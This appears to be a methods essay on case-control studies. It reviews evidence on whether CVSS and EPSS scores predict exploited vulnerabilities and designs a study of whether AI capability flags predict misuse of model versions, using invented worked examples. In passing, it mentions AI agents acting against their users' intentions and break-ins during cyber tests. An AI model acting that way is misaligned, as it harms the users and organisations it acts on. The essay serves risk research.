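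In their 2013 Black Hat security conference talk, *How CVSS is DOSsing your patching policy (and wasting your money)*, Allodi and Massacci complained that the industry lacked a metric with high specificity, which people could use to identify the vulnerabilities they need not worry about. Only 2.6% of vulnerabilities were on Symantec's list, so such a metric would have saved far more work than a slightly better way to catch the dangerous ones.

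### The half of the score that barely varied

The exploitability part of CVSS was nearly constant, though one would expect it to be the best predictor of attacks because it describes how easily an attacker can use a vulnerability. Almost all vulnerabilities in all four datasets scored between 8 and 10 on it, so it could change the base score by less than one point (0.4 × 2 × 1.176 ≈ 0.9), while impact could change it by about seven.

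The reason is that most vulnerabilities get the same ratings. Attackers could reach 87% of those in the National Vulnerability Database over a network, and 95% required no login. Among the vulnerabilities that were attacked, the figures were 97% and 96%. The ratings are useful for the few exceptions, since attackers seldom used a flaw that required them to be at the machine. But a measure can't separate two groups if nearly everything in both gets the same value, and AI capability tests can have the same problem.

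Complexity was the only exploitability rating that varied. CVSS gives a higher score to vulnerabilities that are easier to exploit, but those in exploit kits tended to be harder to exploit, with 63% rated medium complexity, compared with 30% in the National Vulnerability Database. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers accept extra work if the reward is large enough. Consistent with this, 32.5% of attacked vulnerabilities combined medium complexity with high impact, compared with under 8% of all vulnerabilities. When exploitation was easy, attackers seemed to care much less about impact.

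### How much did the matching hide?

Exploitability hardly varies, so CVSS scores differ mostly because of impact, and Allodi and Massacci matched on impact type. This looks like a clear case of overmatching. The threshold of 8 makes it worse. A vulnerability with only partial losses can never score above 7.5, so the vulnerabilities that pass the threshold are roughly those with at least one complete loss. If the sample was chosen to have the same mix of impact types as the attacked vulnerabilities, the matching almost guarantees that a similar share of each group will pass.

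The preprint contains enough data to check how much this mattered. After criticism from the Black Hat audience, Allodi and Massacci added an appendix with results for every combination of controls. Every combination includes matching on impact, but raw counts elsewhere in the preprint show the results without it. The odds ratios below are calculated from their published counts for the National Vulnerability Database, with a threshold of 6.

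| Controls | Sensitivity | Specificity | Odds ratio | Share of sample attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 44.4% | 2.9 | 2.6% |
| Impact | 91.9% | 23.8% | 3.8 | 4.2% |
| Impact, software filter | 88.0% | 28.2% | 2.9 | 11.8% |
| Impact, software filter, year | 83.1% | 28.6% | 2.0 | 15.4% |
| The same, 2009 to 2012 only | 88.2% | 15.7% | 1.3 | 14.0% |
| Impact, year, same software | 76.2% | 20.9% | 0.8 | 63.5% |

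Matching on impact cut the specificity from 44% to 24%. Attacked vulnerabilities more often involved complete losses (52%, compared with 20% in the whole database), so matching filled the sample with vulnerabilities that score highly whether or not anyone attacks them. Much of the poor specificity therefore comes from the study's design. The first row is the better measure of how often CVSS raises false alarms across the whole database.

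The odds ratio, however, rose slightly when Allodi and Massacci matched on impact alone, although the rise may be chance because a typical sample had only four low-scoring attacked vulnerabilities. In an ordinary matched study the odds ratio would have fallen, because the analysis would have compared vulnerabilities within each impact type. They instead matched the sample as a whole to Symantec's list and then divided it into attacked and unattacked vulnerabilities. The shares they report for each impact type imply that about 80% of the attacked vulnerabilities in the sample involved complete losses of confidentiality and integrity, compared with about 50% of the others. Differences in impact could therefore still have contributed to the odds ratio.

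Comparing vulnerabilities from similar software and the same years brought the odds ratio down. This comparison is much easier to defend, because neither the software nor the year is part of the score. Severe vulnerabilities may look more dangerous across the whole database simply because many of them are in popular products that attackers target and Symantec monitors. A company already knows which products it runs, so it needs a score that distinguishes the dangerous vulnerabilities within them. The results suggest that CVSS does this only weakly, if at all.

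The fifth row comes closest to the published results, with risk reductions of 3.4%, 40% and 80% for the three rules. For CVSS alone, the 95% interval runs from −5.0% to 11.6%, which is consistent with the score being either useless or modestly helpful.

The choice of threshold also hid the predictive value of the highest scores. In the unmatched data, attackers had used 8.7% of the vulnerabilities that scored 9 or more and 1.6% of the rest. At that threshold, the sensitivity was only 48%, but the specificity was 87%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.6. The popularity of some software probably also explains some of this difference. Still, selecting vulnerabilities that scored 9 or more from the whole database would have found attacked ones much more often than picking at random.

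### Attacked vulnerabilities among the controls

Allodi and Massacci sampled from each dataset without first removing the vulnerabilities on Symantec's list, so a case could also be a control. This is legitimate and resembles designs in which epidemiologists sample from everyone present at the start of a study. It also let them calculate a risk reduction, which is meaningful only if attacked and unattacked vulnerabilities appear in their natural proportions.

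Matching, though, raised the proportion of vulnerabilities that attackers had used from 2.6% in the whole database to 14% or 15% in the more closely matched samples (last column of the table). Any risk reduction calculated from one of those samples applies to a population with that artificially high proportion.

This also made their estimates less precise. They had 1,277 attacked vulnerabilities but estimated sensitivity only from those drawn into a sample, and a typical sample matched on impact contained 52. The 95% interval for the sensitivity of 91.9% therefore runs from 84% to 98%. The fifth row of the table is based on only 48 attacked vulnerabilities.

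In the last row, each control had to come from the same software and year as a case and have the same impact type. So few vulnerabilities met all these conditions that nearly two-thirds of the controls were also on Symantec's list. Comparing the cases directly with these controls would largely have meant comparing the cases with themselves. Allodi and Massacci avoided this by sorting the sample by attack status, but that left few unattacked vulnerabilities. They also noticed that matching on software made the results noisier. One reason they gave is that product names are a poor guide to which vulnerabilities are alike. For example, a flaw in the WebKit browser engine also affects Safari.

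Risk reduction also depends on how common attacks are, a drawback that would remain even in a perfect sample. In the unmatched data, 27,884 vulnerabilities scored 6 or more. Even if all 1,277 attacked vulnerabilities had been among them, the risk reduction would have been only 4.6%, because most of the group would still have gone unattacked. The actual figure was 2.4%, about half the maximum. Where attacks are rare and the threshold is low, a risk reduction of 4% therefore doesn't prove that a score is worthless, since even perfect sensitivity would not produce a much higher figure.

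### What Symantec could see

All these results treat a vulnerability as unattacked if Symantec had not listed it. In an earlier workshop paper, *A Preliminary Analysis of Vulnerability Scores for Attacks in Wild*, Allodi and Massacci (2012) explain that the list mainly covered threats to home computers. Targeted attacks on particular companies were mostly missing, because victims rarely publish what happened and such attacks seldom lead to an entry in a general antivirus product. Allodi and Massacci chose Symantec's data as the best available but did not consider it complete.

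Missing attacks would affect the sensitivity much more than the specificity. Suppose that Symantec had overlooked 1,000 attacked vulnerabilities. If all of them scored 6 or more, the true sensitivity in the unmatched data would be 88% instead of 79%, and if all of them scored less, it would be 44%. The specificity would stay between 43% and 45% either way, because 1,000 is a small fraction of the vulnerabilities counted as unattacked. The finding that CVSS produces far too many false alarms is therefore much more reliable than the finding that it catches most attacks.

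Symantec could only detect attacks that its products were set up to recognise. The study could not examine whether Symantec's staff paid more attention to vulnerabilities with high scores. If they did, those vulnerabilities would have been more likely to end up on the list, and CVSS would look better than it is. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned of the same problem with medical tests.

### A score designed to predict attacks

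The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, which people had been using CVSS to judge. It updates every day. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, started a working group on EPSS in 2020.

The first version of EPSS was a simple statistical model with 16 inputs that predicted attacks in the first year after a vulnerability's disclosure. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compared how many vulnerabilities a team would have to fix using CVSS or EPSS to cover the same share of those attacked. Fixing only the vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 10 would have covered 14.9% of the attacked ones and required 432 fixes. With EPSS, the team would have needed 61 fixes to cover the same share.

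*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used machine learning and 1,477 inputs. The researchers trained it on data through October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December. They call sensitivity "coverage" and positive predictive value "efficiency". They also report effort, the share of all published vulnerabilities that a team would have to fix.

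| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2, same effort | about 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | |
| EPSS version 3, same coverage | 7.3% | 82% | |

The last two rows allow a comparison with Allodi and Massacci. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 of about 192,000 published vulnerabilities that month, or roughly 4%. At that rate, a CVSS score of 7 or more had a specificity of about 43% and a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Allodi and Massacci's unmatched data from ten years earlier, with a threshold of 6, gave 44% and 1.4. The later test used different sensors and a redesigned version of CVSS, so the agreement is good evidence that these figures reflect the score rather than a quirk of Symantec's data. EPSS had almost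 the same sensitivity in December 2022, but its specificity was about 96% and its likelihood ratio about 20.

Later versions of EPSS have kept these gains. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* that fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing 50.7% of all vulnerabilities and would catch 74.6% of those exploited. Version 4 caught about as many by prioritising only 6% of all vulnerabilities, and 47% of the ones it prioritised were exploited. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. Both reports come from people who develop EPSS.

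EPSS looks worse when tested against other records of attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between April and July 2024. According to Hellsten and colleagues' summary, only 19.9% of the vulnerabilities that the US government later listed as exploited had ever reached an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score at all before they were exploited. A cut-off of 0.5 is high, since version 3 reached its coverage of 82% with a cut-off of 0.088. The missing scores are a more basic limitation, because EPSS can only score published vulnerabilities and so gives no warning of attacks that happen before publication.

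Its record of attacks also has gaps like Symantec's. For version 3, most of the data came from sensors on internet-facing networks that detect known attack patterns. These sensors are good at detecting mass attacks but may miss attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. They also count any attempt, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the vulnerability. The results in the table above therefore show how well EPSS predicts the attacks that such sensors detect.

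### Which information helped

EPSS includes CVSS ratings among its inputs and improves on them by adding information about what attackers and researchers are doing, not by judging severity more accurately. Jacobs and colleagues found that published exploit code contributed more to the predictions than any other type of data. The most influential single input was the number of references in a vulnerability's public record, followed by whether the description mentioned remote attackers and whether it mentioned code execution, which means an attacker can run their own programs on the target. References accumulate when people are paying attention to a vulnerability, sometimes because somebody has already exploited it, and probably don't attract attackers themselves.

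Version 4 also added detections of malware, mentions on hundreds of websites, and information on which vulnerabilities internet scanners look for. Version 5 got better at identifying published code that is likely to be dangerous. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, took a similar approach with a separate score. Its developers started with thousands of possible inputs and kept the 26 that best predicted whether a vulnerability would appear on the US government's list of exploited ones. Only four of the 26 came from the National Vulnerability Database.

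Allodi and Massacci had seen a simpler version of this with exploit kits and, to a lesser extent, public exploit code. Public code alone was a weak sign of attack. When they matched only on impact, the risk reduction among vulnerabilities with public code was 10.5%, and it rose to 33% when they excluded software that Symantec's list did not cover. Public code seems to matter most when it is for software that attackers care about. It is also far from necessary for an attack, since fewer than a third of the vulnerabilities on Symantec's list were in Exploit-DB.

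Much of the information EPSS uses appears only after a vulnerability is disclosed. A base score is available at about the time of disclosure and then stays the same, whereas an EPSS score can change when somebody publishes an exploit. Some of EPSS's advantage therefore comes from predicting later, when the task is easier.

### Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities

The simplest way to use evidence of attacks is to list the vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes such a catalogue, and federal agencies have to fix what is on it. In the test by Jacobs and colleagues, the catalogue contained only 0.5% of all published vulnerabilities. Attackers tried to exploit 53.2% of the vulnerabilities in it during December 2022, but these made up only 5.9% of all the vulnerabilities they targeted that month. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security,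 did better on both measures. Attackers tried to exploit 60.5% of the vulnerabilities it included, which made up 14.9% of all those targeted.

CISA's catalogue thus has the opposite fault to CVSS. Its specificity was about 99.8%, so a listed vulnerability deserves immediate attention. But a team that treated all unlisted vulnerabilities as safe would have ignored 94% of those under attack. Allodi and Massacci wanted a metric that people could use to decide what to leave alone, and the catalogue doesn't provide that.

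Part of the gap arises because the two sources count different things. Hellsten and colleagues note that a vulnerability may be missing from the catalogue because the vendor has not acknowledged it or no patch exists, while the sensors behind EPSS record any attempt they recognise. The catalogue also records past exploitation, so a correctly listed vulnerability that attackers had stopped using by December counted as a false alarm in this test.

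### Popular software and hacked websites

Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore's *Hacking is not random* is a case-control study of why criminals hack some websites and not others. The controls came from a random sample of about 210,000 .com domains. One group of cases was websites hacked to host phishing pages, which imitate a bank or other company to steal passwords. The other was websites hacked to redirect visitors arriving from search engines to unlicensed pharmacies. The main exposure was the software that ran the site.

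The odds ratios for content management systems (software for building and editing websites) were much larger than those for CVSS. Compared with sites that used no such system, sites running WordPress had 4.4 times the odds of being hacked for phishing and 17 times the odds of being hacked for redirection. For Joomla, the odds ratios were 7.1 and 24.

Popularity seems to be an important reason, because an attacker who finds a way into a common system can use it on many more websites. Each time the number of servers running a content management system doubled, the odds of being hacked for phishing rose by 9%. Among versions of WordPress, the odds rose by 20% with each doubling. Popularity had a smaller effect on redirection attacks, which could have been due to chance.

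Sites with the newest version of WordPress had 2.75 times the odds of being hacked for redirection compared with sites on older versions, and up-to-date plugins also tended to fare worse than outdated ones. Popularity may explain this too, since the newest version was also the most widely used. The results don't mean that updates are harmful, and Vasek and colleagues found that updating helped after an attack. Of the sites that updated after being hacked, 17% were hacked again, compared with 33.5% of those that never updated.

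The study of hacked sites could estimate the effect of software popularity because it included popularity in a regression. Its most important finding would have disappeared if each hacked site had been matched with a control that ran the same software. Allodi and Massacci had a good reason to control for software, since they wanted to isolate the contribution of the severity score, but as a result they could learn little about why attackers prefer some products.

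The two types of attack also had different risk factors. Among sites with a content management system, those that shared a server with many others had 2.6 times the odds of being hacked for phishing but only 0.2 times the odds of being hacked for redirection. Averaging over both types would have hidden this difference. Vasek and colleagues make no claim about what share of all websites gets hacked, because they sampled the hacked sites separately from the controls.

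### How many vulnerabilities attackers use now

Estimates of how common exploitation is depend on the sensors used and the period covered. Jacobs and colleagues recorded attempts to exploit 6.4% of published vulnerabilities between July 2016 and December 2022, compared with 2.6% on Symantec's earlier list. In March 2025, Jacobs reported evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities each month, or about 5% of the 239,000 that had a CVSS score.

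Empirical Security (2026) gives a lower figure in its announcement of EPSS version 5, saying that about one in 40 published vulnerabilities (2.5%) is ever exploited. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that attackers had already tried to exploit 6.4% by 2022. The 2.5% may describe a shorter period. A random ranking scored 0.025 in the company's own test, and that score should roughly equal the share of vulnerabilities exploited during the test. Also, 2.5% of the roughly 318,000 published vulnerabilities would be about 8,000, which is close to the number Jacobs and colleagues counted in December 2022.

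Uncertainty about the base rate matters for anyone who has to act on a score. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, a high CVSS score means a 3.5% chance of exploitation if the base rate is 2.5%, and a 7% chance if it is 5%. With version 3 of EPSS, which has a likelihood ratio of 20, the same change in the base rate raises the chance from about 34% to 51%.

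## Designing the study for AI models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case-control study of whether capability scores or flags predict the misuse of AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real-world harm as an unsolved problem. The study is therefore only a design, and any results must be hypothetical.

The closest published work concerns misbehaviour by models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would break its rules. They took users' conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After the release, they counted again in real traffic. The forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although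 the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Some of the bad replies contained forbidden content, which overlaps with misuse, but the study did not track what users did with it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) connects benchmark results to harm, but it relies on expert judgement instead of recorded misuse. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) has a more suitable structure. It rated 6,309 add-ons for AI agents by how much damage they could do, and separately judged whether each was malicious. Of the 338 add-ons judged not to be benign, 315 (93%) were in the top two danger levels, compared with 1,306 of the 5,971 benign ones (22%). However, those verdicts describe the add-ons and do not record harm to anyone.

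### Which models to count separately

The word "model" can mean a family such as Claude, a single version, or a version combined with particular tools. The version suits this study best. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats each set of trained weights as its own version, with its own release date, name and price. The paper tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. A version's weights don't change after release, so a score from before release still applies when somebody misuses it. A family has no single score, and some of its versions may carry a flag while others don't.

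A version combined with its tools would be closer to what an attacker uses, and Barnett and Thiergart's example shows how much the tools can matter. For models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) treats each hosting company's service as a separate object, because hosts may compress the weights or add their own safety layers. But developers don't score every combination of version, tools and host, and reports of misuse are even less detailed. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that reports of AI-enabled fraud don't always name the model. The practical solution is to count each version separately and note the tools and host when a report mentions them.

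The study should count Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one version, because they differ only in their safeguards and share a capability score, but it should record which product the attacker used. Unannounced updates are harder to handle. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that developers may change a chatbot between two observations, so that people recorded as having the same exposure have used different systems. The study could count a new version whenever the weights change and exclude versions that nobody tested separately. This loses data, but it avoids giving some models their predecessors' scores.

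### What counts as a case

A case is a model version that a credible report identifies as the one used in a misuse event, within one harm area and above a stated severity. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a four-part template for making this definition precise: who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event counts, and over what period. A cyber study using this template might count how many of the publicly available versions were used by attackers to break into a real organisation in each quarter of 2026.

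The severity threshold has to differ between harm areas. In cyber, a study could require that a victim lost data, money or a service. In biology, requiring a completed attack would probably leave no cases, so the study would have to accept documented preparation, such as the evidence behind a criminal charge. The areas also need separate analyses, because a biology flag is not meant to predict fraud. In their study of hacked websites, Vasek and colleagues found that even two kinds of hacking had different risk factors.

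Every case should be based on an identifiable event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, with a combined estimated harm count of 10,014 to 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that count, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Entries like these may describe serious problems, but they can't show that somebody misused a particular model version on a particular date.

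The definition also excludes harm that models do of their own accord. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but that does not by itself make them misuse. Accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and three real-world incidents in Anthropic's own cyber tests, don't count either. Anthropic described its three incidents in a statement of 30 July 2026, cited by *the perilous state of frontier ai*. Developers run their most demanding cyber tests on their most capable models, which are also the most likely to carry a flag. Counting accidents as misuse would therefore create an association between flags and misuse even if attackers ignored capability.

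### Which score counts as the exposure

The exposure is the flag or capability score that the developer assigned to the model before release, in the same harm area as the misuse. Later flags and scores don't count because a developer that learns of an attack may retest the model or become more cautious about it, in which case the misuse caused the flag.

Scores also depend on whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared four models on chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, answered 70–75% correctly, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models complied with 10–15%. Including refusals in the score would therefore put o1 and GPT-4o far apart,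 even though their capability scores are similar.

The study asks whether capability predicts misuse, so it should use scores from models tested without safeguards. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, likewise treats capability as a potential for harm rather than actual harm. The researchers should record safeguards separately, because safeguards can hide a real association between capability and misuse. Companies usually keep versions without safeguards private, so outsiders depend on the scores developers choose to publish, and it is uncertain how comparable those scores are.

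Models like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted without naming a cyber threshold, may or may not count as flagged, depending on the rule. A strict rule would flag only models that meet the definition, and a looser one would also flag models with restricted access. The researchers could use the strict rule for the main result and check whether the looser rule changes that result.

### Controls from the same date

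For each misuse event, the researchers would list the model versions available on that date and draw controls from that list. There are enough versions to choose from. Zhang and colleagues used data on 785 versions from 64 developers, which the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis collected between April 2024 and October 2026. But the list changes quickly. A leading version's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within about twelve weeks, and developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months.

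The relevant date for drawing controls is when the misuse happened, which may be months before anyone reports it. Suppose 90% of misused versions were flagged, and the share of flagged versions on the market rose from 40% in January to 60% in July. For misuse in January, the correct odds ratio is (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.6), or 13.5. A researcher who drew the controls in July, when the reports came out, would get 6. Kerr and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies that ignore changes in exposure over time, where the error also pulls the odds ratio towards 1.

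A version restricted to vetted organisations should be on the list only if the attacker could have had access to it. Versions that somebody misused at another time should stay on the list, for the same reason that epidemiologists let people who fall ill later serve as controls.

### Matching and the risk of overmatching

Researchers might also match on release date, open or closed weights, price and language. Pearce (2016) warns in *Analysis of matched case-control studies* that matching alone does not remove confounding. Matching on these four factors also risks overmatching.

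Matching on release date carries a high risk of overmatching. Newer models are more capable and more likely to be flagged, so two versions from the same month will often both be flagged or both unflagged, and such pairs provide no information about the effect of a flag. A version's age probably affects misuse mainly through how many people use it, which researchers can measure directly. They should match on whether a version was available at the time, and on release date only within broad bands, if at all.

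Price is also closely tied to capability. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Zhang and colleagues took capability into account and found that a 10% lower price went with a market share about 7% higher. Their data cover a different period, but part of the difference probably arises because better models cost more, which hides the effect of price when capability is ignored. Matching on price would therefore partly match on capability, which is the exposure. It would also partly match on whether weights are open or closed, because closed models tend to cost more.

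The case for matching on open or closed weights is stronger. Attackers may prefer open models because nobody can withdraw them, but developers can't watch how people use open models, so misuse may go unrecorded. Closed models are also more likely to be at the frontier and so to be flagged. These differences could distort the comparison for reasons unrelated to capability. Matching still carries some risk of overmatching, since a developer may keep a model's weights closed because of the flag. Analysing open and closed models separately would show whether the result differs between them.

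Language matters mainly because it affects whether people find out about misuse. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports over-represent events reported in English. If developers working in other languages also published fewer flags, flags would seem to predict misuse when they actually predicted press coverage. Matching on a version's main language would help, but if nearly all versions in one language had the same flag status, those versions would add almost nothing to the result.

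### A worked example

In an invented example, researchers find 20 AI model versions that were each misused in one documented event. For each event, they draw two controls from the versions available on the date of the event, giving every version the same chance of selection.

| | Misused versions | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

The sensitivity is 18 / 20, or 90%. The specificity is 16 / 40, or 40%, assuming that few of the available versions were misused and that the controls therefore represent the rest well. The odds ratio is

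(18 × 16) / (2 × 24) = 6.

A simple analysis that ignores the matching is enough to show how uncertain this is. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

√(1/18 + 1/2 + 1/24 + 1/16) ≈ 0.81.

The logarithm of 6 is about 1.79. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 0.20 to 3.38, which corresponds to odds ratios from about 1.2 to 30. The true association could therefore be very weak or very strong.

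About three-quarters of the variance comes from the two unflagged cases (the 1/2 under the square root). If the researchers had classified one more of the 20 misused versions as unflagged, the odds ratio would have been 3.8, with an interval from 0.95 to 15. That interval includes 1, so a single debatable flag could determine whether the result is statistically significant.

### Why usage volume matters most

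Even a precise odds ratio of 6 could be misleading, because popular models will turn up in more misuse whatever their scores. Someone who wants to commit fraud is likely to start with the model already open on their computer. Use is also very concentrated. Zhang and colleagues found that in a typical week the ten largest versions accounted for 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter.

Capability makes models more popular. One analysis compared versions from the same developer, controlling for price, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in general capability multiplied a version's market share by about fifteen. Because popular models have more users who could misuse them, any test of general ability might appear to predict misuse, even if it tested something unrelated, such as knowledge of poetry.

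Mengesha and colleagues show how much adjusting for use can matter. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they assume that OpenAI's figures also apply to other companies' chatbots.

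A case-control study can make the same adjustment by choosing controls in proportion to use. For example, researchers could pick requests at random from everything people ask of AI models and record whether the model that handled each one carried a flag. A version that handles a tenth of all requests has a one-in-ten chance of being selected on each draw. The odds ratio then estimates a ratio of rates, as in Pearce's example of sampling by time at risk, except that the rates are per unit of use instead of per unit of time.

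Let *M*₁ and *M*₀ be the numbers of misuse events involving flagged and unflagged models, and *U*₁ and *U*₀ the total use of each group. The odds of a flag are *M*₁/*M*₀ among the cases and, on average, *U*₁/*U*₀ among the controls. The odds ratio is then

(*M*₁ / *M*₀) / (*U*₁ / *U*₀) = (*M*₁ / *U*₁) / (*M*₀ / *U*₀).

The right-hand side is the rate of misuse per unit of use for flagged models, divided by the rate for unflagged models. The controls must still come from the same dates as the events. Every event counts, so a version misused in five events enters the study five times. The analysis should allow for these repeats, because we learn less about flags from five events with one version than from five events with different versions.

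In the worked example, the method could give very different answers from the same 18 flagged and 2 unflagged cases, depending on how much people use the flagged models.

| How researchers draw the 40 controls | Flagged | Not flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version has the same chance | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| By use, if flagged models handle 75% of it | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| By use, if flagged models handle 90% of it | 36 | 4 | 1 |

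In the last row, people misuse flagged models exactly as much as the models' popularity would suggest. The flag still identifies models that people misuse, but a list of the most popular models might do just as well. The 40% specificity from the worked example applies only to the first row. When researchers sample by use, the share of unflagged controls describes requests rather than models.

If researchers knew the use and flag status of every version, they could calculate the rates directly without sampling. Sampling saves work when they have to read long documents by hand to find out whether a version was flagged.

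### How to measure use

The result can depend on whether researchers measure use in tokens, requests, users or spending. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), open-weight models earn about 15% of the money spent on OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens, which must therefore be about 45%. As an extreme example, suppose that every closed model were flagged and no open-weight model were. If 18 of 20 cases involved flagged models, the odds ratio would be about 7.4 with use measured in tokens and 1.6 with use measured in dollars.

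Neither measure is ideal. OpenRouter cautions that its public rankings count tokens or requests, and that some models are wordier than others. An agent running overnight may use more tokens than a thousand people asking short questions, but the thousand people are more likely to include a criminal. Spending gives too little weight to cheap models. The number of active users would probably be the best measure for fraud by individuals, but developers rarely publish it for each version.

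Ideally, the measure would cover the kind of work relevant to the harm. For cyber misuse, programming use is more relevant than total use, and Zhang and colleagues found that the two change at different speeds. A leading version's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks, compared with seven months for role-play, and its share of translation doesn't decline.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. It leaves out the developers' own consumer apps, large companies with negotiated contracts, and people who run open models on their own computers. If attackers often run open models this way, the study will underestimate the use of those models and overestimate their misuse per unit of use. Parikh and colleagues similarly object that data from AI platforms cover only active users and so can't show how common use is in the population.

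### Following the attacker's choice

Researchers could instead start from each misuse event and ask which models the attacker might have chosen. They would compare the chosen model with the others available to that attacker on that date, using a conditional logistic model. If *x* is a version's capability score and *u* its share of use at the time, the probability that an attacker chooses version *i* is

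*u*ᵢ exp(*βx*ᵢ) / Σ *u*ⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ),

where the sum in the denominator covers every version in the choice set. The researchers multiply these probabilities over all events and find the *β* that makes the observed choices most likely. If *β* is zero, attackers choose as ordinary users do, and a positive *β* means that they favour high-scoring models more than ordinary users do.

Here is an invented choice among three models. In the last column, each extra point of capability doubles a model's appeal (*β* ≈ 0.69).

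| Model | Share of use | Score | Chance if *β* = 0 | Chance if *β* ≈ 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 50% | 26% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 30% | 32% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 20% | 42% |

Leaving out *u* would be a serious mistake. Ordinary buyers already strongly prefer capable models, so without it, attackers who chose models the same way as everyone else would seem to be seeking out dangerous ones.

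Anything that stays the same within an event, such as the attacker's skill or the date, cancels out of the formula because it affects the numerator and every term of the denominator equally. Epidemiologists use the same method for matched sets. According to a textbook from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, the calculations become extremely demanding when a set contains many cases as well as many controls. They are easy here because each event has only one case, the chosen model.

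The hard part is deciding which models belong in the choice set. An attacker may have no account with some companies, may live in a country they don't serve, or may lack the hardware to run a large open model. Even legitimate users often don't compare models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, although switching is easy there. An attacker who habitually uses one model chose it long before the event, perhaps when different models were available. If a report names several models, researchers would also have to decide whether to count them all or only the one that contributed most to the attack.

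The formula also assumes that a new version takes users from all the others in proportion to their shares, but an update to a model probably takes most of its users from the previous version of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that, for ordinary buyers, a developer's own newer versions account for about a tenth of the share that an older version loses under this assumption. This rises to about a third if versions from the same developer are treated as close substitutes.

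The model-level study tests whether a flag identifies the versions that somebody will misuse, which is what a developer or regulator wants to know before a release. The event-level study tests whether people who have already decided to do harm prefer models with higher scores. If flagged models handle 90% of use, as in the last row of the earlier table, the model-level study could find a link between flags and misuse even if these people have no such preference.

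Neither approach shows whether withholding a model would prevent misuse, because the records contain only what attackers did with the models they had. An attacker who couldn't get model C might give up or switch to model B.

### What to fix in advance

The study involves many choices that could reasonably be made in different ways, so researchers could keep adjusting the design until they found the result they wanted. To prevent this, they should publish a plan before they connect any scores to misuse. The plan should state the severity threshold for each harm area, the rule for flags, any cut-off for scores, the measure of use and the main statistical test. Cut-offs need particular care because Allodi and Massacci's results differed between thresholds of 6 and 9.

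The plan should also name a simple prediction that the flags have to beat. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their method would forecast misbehaviour better than assuming no change from the previous model. The method did better in 11 of 20 categories, but the registered test found no overall advantage (*p* = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed substantially, and without the registration they could have presented that as the main finding. For AI misuse, the obvious simple prediction is that attackers use whichever models are most popular.

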